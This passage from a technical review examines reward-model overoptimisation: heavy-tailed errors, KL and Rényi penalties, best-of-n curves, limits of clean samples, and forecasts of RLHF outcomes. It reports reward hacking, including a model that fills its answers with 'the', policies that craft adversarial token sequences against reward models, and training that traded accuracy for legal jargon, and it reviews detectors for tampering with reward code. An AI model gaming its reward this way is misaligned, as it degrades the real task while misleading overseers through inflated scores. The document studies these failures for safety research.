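They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which makes this positive. The correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected options still approaches zero, but they call the case benign because the true reward keeps rising. Their assumption is stricter than necessary. The sum a + c is the covariance between the true reward and the proxy, so the result requires only that the two be positively correlated. Jointly normal rewards are therefore an unusually favourable case, in which every r-correlated proxy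 is safe to optimise.

In the other case, the true reward is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error is a power law that tends to be larger when the true reward is smaller. Selection drives the true reward towards its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The average true reward above a cut-off of 100 is about 0.0001 if the error's tail falls off as t^−2, and about 0.000001 if it falls off as t^−3. A lighter power-law tail therefore isn't always safer, although this effect comes from the particular way the error depends on the true reward.

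### Whether training finds these policies

Theorem 1 shows that bad policies exist close to the base policy, but not that training will find them. In the first row of the table of tail moves, the outcomes above 10,000 have a base probability of one in a trillion. A training run that sampled a billion answers from the base policy would have a 0.1% chance of seeing even one of them.

Kwa and colleagues also note that the policies in the theorem are only one family with high penalised reward. They think ordinary training is more likely to increase the proxy reward and the KL divergence together, which may also improve the true reward. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy gets most of its proxy reward from rare, extreme answers, making those answers more extreme raises the proxy reward most, and the policy can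 stay at the target if its ordinary answers move back towards the base policy's.

Training can reach rare, extreme errors if each small step toward them raises the reward. To show this, Kwa and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters and added an artificial heavy-tailed error to its reward, based on how often an answer contained the word "the". They held KL divergence to a target. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later, its answers were full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Each extra "the" raised the reward, so the model never had to find a one-in-a-trillion answer by chance. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of the reward would have prevented this.

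*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) created heavy tails differently, by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes extreme scores much larger. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a penalty on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, it rose and levelled off. At order 2, Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), so the penalty on the first move in the table of tail moves would be 13.8 instead of 0.02.

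The comparison probably makes Rényi divergence look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. Their theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise at a given divergence, but it covers only tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some known positive θ. That excludes every power law, including t^−3. A chi-squared penalty does not need this assumption about the tails if the error has finite variance.

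In another experiment, the heavy tail was not built in. A policy learned to attack a reward model by producing token sequences that needn't make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavy right tail, and the score from another reward model rose and then fell. Reward models that look well behaved on ordinary text can therefore give extreme scores to text that a policy has been trained to find.

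### What the tails of real reward models look like

Proofs for KL-penalised training still tend to assume light tails. For instance, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) allows for a misspecified model but leaves heavy tails to future work. Several groups have now studied the distribution of real reward scores.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long, and had Starling score another 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but there was no clear sign of a power law in the Hill estimator,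 a standard measure of tail weight based on the largest values.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, not far above ordinary text, and Llama would almost never write it, since its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Sampling only from the best-scoring 1/600,000 of Llama's answers would raise the reward far more for the same KL divergence. The search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

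Later measurements mostly agree:

- *BEACON* (2025) found scores from a Nemotron reward model to be approximately normal, with occasional outliers on the low side.
- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top 20% of scores from a Skywork reward model fitted a normal tail on competition mathematics problems, although the rest of the distribution did not look normal.
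- Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. Their gold model's scores were skewed towards low values, so the longer tail was on the side that selection avoids.

However, tail measurements are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the tail index of toxicity scores for language models' output, not reward scores. The index is zero for a tail that falls exponentially and ⅓ for one that falls like t^−3. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The index also depended on the scale. Toxicity probabilities between 0 and 1 gave apparent indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the indices were near zero or slightly negative after a standard transformation to an unbounded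 scale. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), estimates from the Hill method also depend on how many of the largest values count as the tail. Using too few makes the estimate noisy, while using too many brings in values from the middle of the distribution.

The sample sizes in Kwa and colleagues' tests were reasonable by this standard. The top 5% of their 16,000 Llama answers is 800 values, for which the formula Zhou uses gives a standard error of about 0.035 when the tail index is near zero. That is easily small enough to distinguish a light tail from t^−3. But this assumes that any power law is already visible in the top 5%. If one answer in 100,000 had an error drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest had normally distributed errors, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing no answer of the first kind.

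A more basic problem is that these studies measured the tail of the proxy reward, not the tail of its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because adding a heavy-tailed error to an unrelated true reward would give a heavy-tailed proxy. The exception, which they consider unusual, is when the error and the true reward are both heavy-tailed and their extremes cancel.

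El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how this could easily happen. Suppose an answer gets an ordinary score of 1, but following it leads to a disaster with a true reward of −10,000. The error is then 10,001. If such disasters follow a power law, the error has a heavy tail even though the proxy does not. This seems less unusual than Kwa and colleagues suggest, because many scores have a narrow range while many real losses, such as financial ones, vary widely.

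El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and actual user satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest estimate had an actual satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The errors looked heavy-tailed, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute to the feedback loop between the system and its user. They present the example as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems.

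Measuring the tail of the error itself requires the true reward. Gui and colleagues could do this because they used tasks with checkable answers. For 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, they sampled 32 answers per prompt and checked whether those the model ranked near the top were worse than average. Such failures were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate experiment, they sampled 256 answers to each mathematics problem. Best-of-n accuracy did not clearly decline for any of the four reward models when the model could see the question. When they hid the question from one model, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

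This is encouraging, and better evidence than the shape of the distribution of a proxy's scores. But a checkable answer is either right or wrong, so the true reward in these experiments could never fall below zero. The experiments can measure how often a reward model prefers a wrong answer, but not how much harm a wrong answer might do elsewhere.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose an expert scores 1,000 independent answers from the base policy and finds no serious failures. A policy with a 0.3% failure rate would still produce a sample this clean about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If the largest possible loss from a failure is L, this limits the average loss from failures to at most 0.003 × L, which is 0.03 for L = 10 and may be acceptable, but is 3,000 for L = 1 million.

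Optimisation loosens the limit further. Best-of-10 can make any answer up to ten times as likely, so it could raise a failure rate of 0.3% to as much as 3%. The expert would need to read 10,000 answers without finding a failure to give best-of-10 the same limit that 1,000 gave the base policy.

Without some value for L, the readings put no limit on the average loss. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no statistical method can put a useful confidence limit on a mean if the only assumption is that the mean exists. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 readings and returns an upper limit on the average loss that is right at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution of losses. For any number B, however large, we can alter the distribution by adding a loss that has a one-in-a-billion probability and is so large that the average exceeds B. A sample of 1,000 readings will almost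 certainly not include the new loss, so the rule behaves practically as it did before. Any limit below B is now wrong, so the rule can return one at most about 5% of the time. Since this holds for every B, the rule must return infinity at least 95% of the time, even when every reading is zero.

The same kind of argument showed that no rule could bound the projected angle from the training record alone. It also applies here, even though the samples measure the true reward itself.

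The designer therefore has to assume something about the tail, but it needn't be a strict maximum loss. Suppose the designer assumes that the average squared loss is at most 1. Failures that happen at most 0.3% of the time can then add no more than √0.003, or about 0.055, to the average loss. But the designer can't verify this assumption from the same sample, because one rare loss could also make the average squared loss arbitrarily large.

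Tests of whole optimisation curves have the same limitation. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can show that best-of-n will keep improving beyond the size of the set. In one of their simulations, the error followed a power law with a steep tail, falling as t^−30 for errors of size t. In theory, this error must eventually bring the true reward back to the base policy's average. Yet the true reward kept rising up to n = 512, the largest n they tried, just as it did with normally distributed errors. They advise designers never to extrapolate a rising curve.

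### Limiting the size of the rewards

If the designer can limit the error, KL divergence becomes a useful safeguard again. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple bound for an error that always lies in an interval of width M. Moving from the base policy to a policy at a given KL divergence changes the average error by at most

M · √( KL / 2 )

The proof has two steps. First, the averages of a quantity with range M under two distributions differ by at most M times the total variation distance between the distributions. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

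For a KL divergence of 0.02, the bound is 0.1 × M. If M is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.3, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2. The method in Theorem 1 no longer works, because moving 0.001 of the probability into the tail changes the average error by at most 0.001 × M.

The bound is informative only for fairly small changes to the policy. At a KL divergence of 2 it equals M, which is the most the average error could change anyway. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about n = 19, by the usual formula. The bound also limits only how much the average error can grow, so it doesn't show that optimisation will improve the true reward.

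Clipping the proxy reward removes the incentive to pursue absurdly high scores, as in the experiment with the word "the", but it does not by itself bound M. Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But M is the range of the error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward, and clipping the proxy does not limit the true reward.

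Limiting the range of the scores may not change the outcome of best-of-n sampling because, as Gui and colleagues note, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. If the designer squeezes all scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, the procedure picks the same answers, with the same consequences.

For KL-penalised training, we can apply Theorem 1 to losses instead of proxy rewards. Suppose the proxy lies between 0 and 1, but the true loss exceeds t with probability t^−3. Then some policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the base policy has an average true loss about 15 higher than the base policy's, while its proxy reward differs by at most about 0.001. The proxy and the KL penalty therefore do little to push training either towards such a policy or away from it.

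Clipping can even introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the designer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

To put a limit on the true loss, a designer has to know what the system can affect. Certifying an angle takes the same knowledge, because it requires a cap on the true reward. In some cases the designer can create the limit. A trading agent with $10,000 in its account and no ability to borrow can't lose more than that, so 1,000 clean readings limit its average loss from failures to about $30. The largest possible loss from an insulin pump is the patient's life, and 1,000 clean readings would still leave room for a fatal error rate of 0.3%.

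## Whether an error measured before optimisation still holds after it

A designer who measures a proxy's error before training has to rely on that measurement for behaviour the system hasn't shown yet. Supporters of this approach think early measurements are good enough. Sceptics answer that optimisation moves a system towards behaviour the proxy overrates, and that early measurements include few examples of such behaviour.

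A proxy's average error can grow under optimisation even if the proxy doesn't change. Suppose there are two actions, and the proxy scores one correctly and overrates the other by 10. If the base policy takes the overrated action one time in 1,000, its average error is 0.01. An optimised policy that always takes that action has an average error of 10. The density-ratio inequality still holds in this case, but the bound it gives is 1,000 times the measured error. The dispute is about whether real optimisation comes close to this worst case, and whether a designer could tell beforehand.

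### Curves measured with a stand-in for the true reward

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on the pattern that Gao and colleagues set. Their gold model has 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve from the one for best-of-n:

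d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and beyond that point more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

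Gao and colleagues attribute part of the coefficient α to ordinary noise in the proxy, which is present from the start, and attribute the coefficient β mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers. Early measurements are therefore much better evidence about α than about β.

Suppose α is 1. By the best-of-n formula, best-of-2 raises the gold score by 0.42 if β is 0.1 and by 0.40 if β is 0.2. But the curve peaks at about best-of-200 billion if β is 0.1, and at about best-of-1,400 if β is 0.2. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, a designer who already knew α would need about 11,000 gold scores at best-of-2 to tell the two curves apart at two standard errors. The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is also sensitive to the coefficients. It moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 when α/β rises from 2 to 2.5.

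Measurements taken later in optimisation can predict further ahead. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. This prediction reached less far than the increase in n suggests, because d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. They caution that the curves may no longer hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

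A limit on KL divergence doesn't carry over from one optimiser to another. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A designer who stopped reinforcement learning at the divergence where best-of-n peaked would have stopped much too early.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues found one four years later, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested each on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the number of answers, n, at which best-of-n had the highest gold score.

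The height of this peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, this fit explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M never explained more than about 57%. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The choice makes little practical difference, since at 30 million comparisons the two curves' predicted gains over the smallest dataset would differ by only about 10%.

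These results confirm that the gold score also rises and then stalls or falls in newer and larger models. As described earlier, Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain, but this doesn't limit the loss.

Their recommended limit on KL divergence also depends on p, the share of relevant answers, which they call a stylised quantity. A designer who overestimates p tenfold will allow an n about ten times too large. In the experiments, they used the gold scores to find every peak. They leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

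### Whether one proxy's curve predicts another's

A designer with a new proxy would like to reuse an existing fitted curve. Gao and colleagues come closest to offering this, because their coefficients change smoothly with proxy size, so a designer can estimate the peak for a given size from the trend. But they chose their formulas after looking at the data for all the proxies, so the agreement shows that the formulas fit those proxies, not that they predict the results for a new one. Aouad and colleagues fitted separate constants for each proxy size, noise level and selection method.

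The general shape of the curve does seem to hold for other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. But the constants were again fitted to those judgements, so a designer who uses the formula still needs new measurements to locate the peak.

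Sometimes there may be no useful rise in the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model trained on legal questions, where the experimenters could check its answers.

| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy at these steps was measured on only 84 questions, so the individual figures are noisy. The final result, measured on 320 questions, is clearer. Full training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words.

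The small KL values in the table are probably averages per token, which add up over an answer. If they were divergences between whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between steps 15 and 45 to about 8 percentage points. The measured fall is 17 points, so the values can't be whole-answer divergences unless the accuracies are badly off. A designer who used them in a bound for whole answers would greatly underestimate how far the policy had moved.

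### Forecasts fixed before training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of measurements made before training, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They wanted to predict what happens when a developer edits a proxy and continues training. They made eight edited versions of a reward model, which raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the control, left the rewards for these features unchanged. They trained six starting policies against each version, making 54 runs, and fixed all their forecasts before the first run.

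They measure error as the proxy score minus the average score from two stronger reward models, all on standardised scales. They call this gap "rent", a term from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). To forecast how an edit would change the gap, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the starting policy, then calculated the covariance, among answers to the same prompt, between the gap and the change in score that the edit caused. If an edit raises the scores of answers that the proxy already overrates, the gap should grow.

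Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits accurately by their effect on the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, and the same happened under a second reinforcement learning algorithm. When Wang and colleagues tested real upgrades to the reward model instead of artificial edits, the ranking still held at step 200.

Forecasts of the policy's behaviour held up better. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in formatting and similar features at step 200 for which forecasts from the six starting policies agreed. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes. This excludes two edits that made answers extremely long, which they set aside under a rule fixed in advance. Early samples were therefore useful for predicting how the policy's behaviour would change, but by step 200 they could be misleading about which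 edit did most harm.

A follow-up analysis linked the reversal to how much further the policy had moved. When the covariance was recalculated at a later checkpoint, it had sometimes grown or changed sign. This supports the sceptics' doubts about a single early measurement, but it also suggests that repeating the measurement could help.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much repeated measurement might help. Suppose a designer covers the distance d in k equal stages, collecting fresh labels and training a new proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. Four stages would add 1.39βd. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also reports that frequent audits against gold scores during training limit the gap.

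### An exact formula for the loss

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an identity for the true reward a designer loses by training on a proxy instead of on the true reward. It applies to the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, which multiplies each answer's base probability by the weight

w = e^(reward/λ) / (average of e^(reward/λ) under the base policy)

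The average true reward after training is the base policy's average of the true reward times w. Because w averages 1, the gain over the base policy equals the covariance between the true reward and w. Applying this once to training on the true reward and once to training on the proxy, then subtracting, gives

loss = Cov( true reward, w_true − w_proxy )

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers. The published version rewrites w_proxy in terms of the proxy's error, but the two are equal.

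The three-answer example, in which the rare worst answer gets the highest proxy score, shows how the loss depends on λ. The base policy's average quality is 0.743.

| λ | Weight on the rare answer | Quality after training on the proxy | After training on true quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 11.6 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.005 | 34.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

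A designer can calculate the second column without the true reward, because w_proxy requires only samples from the base policy and their proxy scores. The same samples are enough to calculate the proxy gain and the KL divergence. The loss also depends on the true reward and w_true, which the designer can't calculate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain the loss in terms of the proxy's error, but the error alone doesn't determine even whether the loss is positive or negative. For example, a proxy that doubles every true reward can have large errors, yet training on it gives a higher true reward than training on the true reward at the same λ.

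To decide whether to train at all, the designer only needs to know the gain in true reward over the base policy, which is Cov(true reward, w_proxy). An expert can score a sample of the base policy's answers, and the designer can weight those scores by w_proxy to estimate the trained policy's true reward. This is probably the best reply to the sceptics, because it uses scores collected before optimisation without assuming that the average error stays the same afterwards.

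This method works only if the sample contains the answers that training will favour. If the expert scores 100 random answers in the three-answer example, there is a 13% chance that none of them is the rare one. In that case, at λ = 0.005, the designer would expect a quality of 0.90 and get 0.55. The designer can reduce this risk by scoring a very large sample with the proxy, which takes little effort, and then drawing answers from it in proportion to their weights for the expert to read. This amounts to testing the optimised policy before training it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly uses limited gold readings to choose the weights of the models it combines when generating answers.

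Real training may also fail to produce the ideal policy. On a safety task, the theoretical limit on the gain in reward was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, but the two reinforcement learning algorithms that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested reached only 2.12 and 2.08, even after extensive tuning. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the policy's response to an edit levelled off at about half the size that theory implies for the ideal policy. Calculations for the ideal policy therefore cannot safely replace measurements of the trained one.

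Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss:

loss ≤ (W/λ) × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square error)

The standard deviation and the error are both measured on the base policy's answers, so a designer could in principle estimate them before training. W is an upper limit on the weights. It can be set to 1 divided by the probability of the rarest answer, which gives 50 in the three-answer example. At λ = 0.1 the bound is then 16.9, while the actual loss is 0.06 and no two answers differ in quality by more than 0.5. For a language model, whose rarest answers are extremely improbable, this value of W is too large to be useful. W can instead be set to e^(2B/λ), where B is the largest absolute reward, but with B = 1 and λ = 0.1 that is about 500 million.

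The error in the bound can be impossible to measure from comparisons. Suppose some answers use a search tool and others don't, and people only compare answers of the same kind. If the designer added 1,000 to the proxy score of every answer that uses the tool, the proxy would fit these comparisons, and any held-out ones collected in the same way, as well as before. But strong optimisation would then make the system search every time, whether or not searching helps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest asking people how much better one answer is than another, but the designer would also need comparisons between answers that use the tool and answers that don't.

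### Detecting a symptom and bounding a loss

Stress tests can reveal signs of exploitation without a true score. They change an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its quality and check whether the proxy score moves. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting formatting while keeping every other character. Removing headers and bold text lowered the proxy score by 0.17 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, and removing all of these together lowered it by 0.49. Adding the separate effects would therefore have missed more than half of the combined effect. Stress tests also can't cover flaws that nobody thought of.

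Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran six automatic detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 simulated environments. On the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so about one alarm in five was false and they missed nearly one in five cases of hacking.

Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, so a designer without the true reward couldn't use them. The other four look for the following:

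- unusual statistical patterns in the reward
- action sequences that were rare in normal behaviour
- scores far outside the usual range
- unauthorised changes to the code that computes the reward

The error rates are for the whole system, so a designer can't tell from them how well these four detectors would do alone. Shihab and colleagues also used the expert labels to set the alarm thresholds. Three of the four detectors react to unusual behaviour, which could equally be a new and better way of doing the task.

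*EvalStop* stops a training run when a separate evaluation score has fallen several times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. It detected hacking with 98% precision and 99% recall, but this was in a simulator whose designers had decided which runs would involve hacking. In a real system, its accuracy would depend on whether the evaluation score falls when the true reward does. The evaluation gives the method limited access to the true reward, but a poor evaluation would be another proxy.

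Even a very accurate detector doesn't bound the loss, because recall doesn't measure how much harm the missed cases do. As with rare, extreme errors, the designer would need a separate limit on the loss from a missed case. A detector can still help the designer decide when to pause and ask an expert, but if it flags nothing, the designer can't conclude that the true reward is within a given distance of the proxy.

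### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of this by experiment. One group would measure the true reward on the base policy's behaviour and publish a bound on the loss for each amount of optimisation. A second group would then train the policies and check the bound against true-reward measurements that the first group had never seen. Wang and colleagues have come closest so far, because they fixed their forecasts in advance. But they predicted directions, relative sizes and rankings rather than a maximum loss, and they again used reward models in place of people.

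A method would have to give a correct bound on 59 independent tasks in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it does so at least 95% of the time, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Training runs that share a reward model or a base policy wouldn't count as independent. The tests should also cover several optimisers, because a KL limit that works for best-of-n can fail for reinforcement learning. At least some of the tasks should have outcomes that people can check without a reward model.

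The second group should also continue training well past the point where the proxy and the true reward diverge. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a ranking that would have passed a check at step 30 was backwards by step 200. The test should also score how much useful optimisation each bound allows, because a method that always predicts an unlimited loss would never be wrong.
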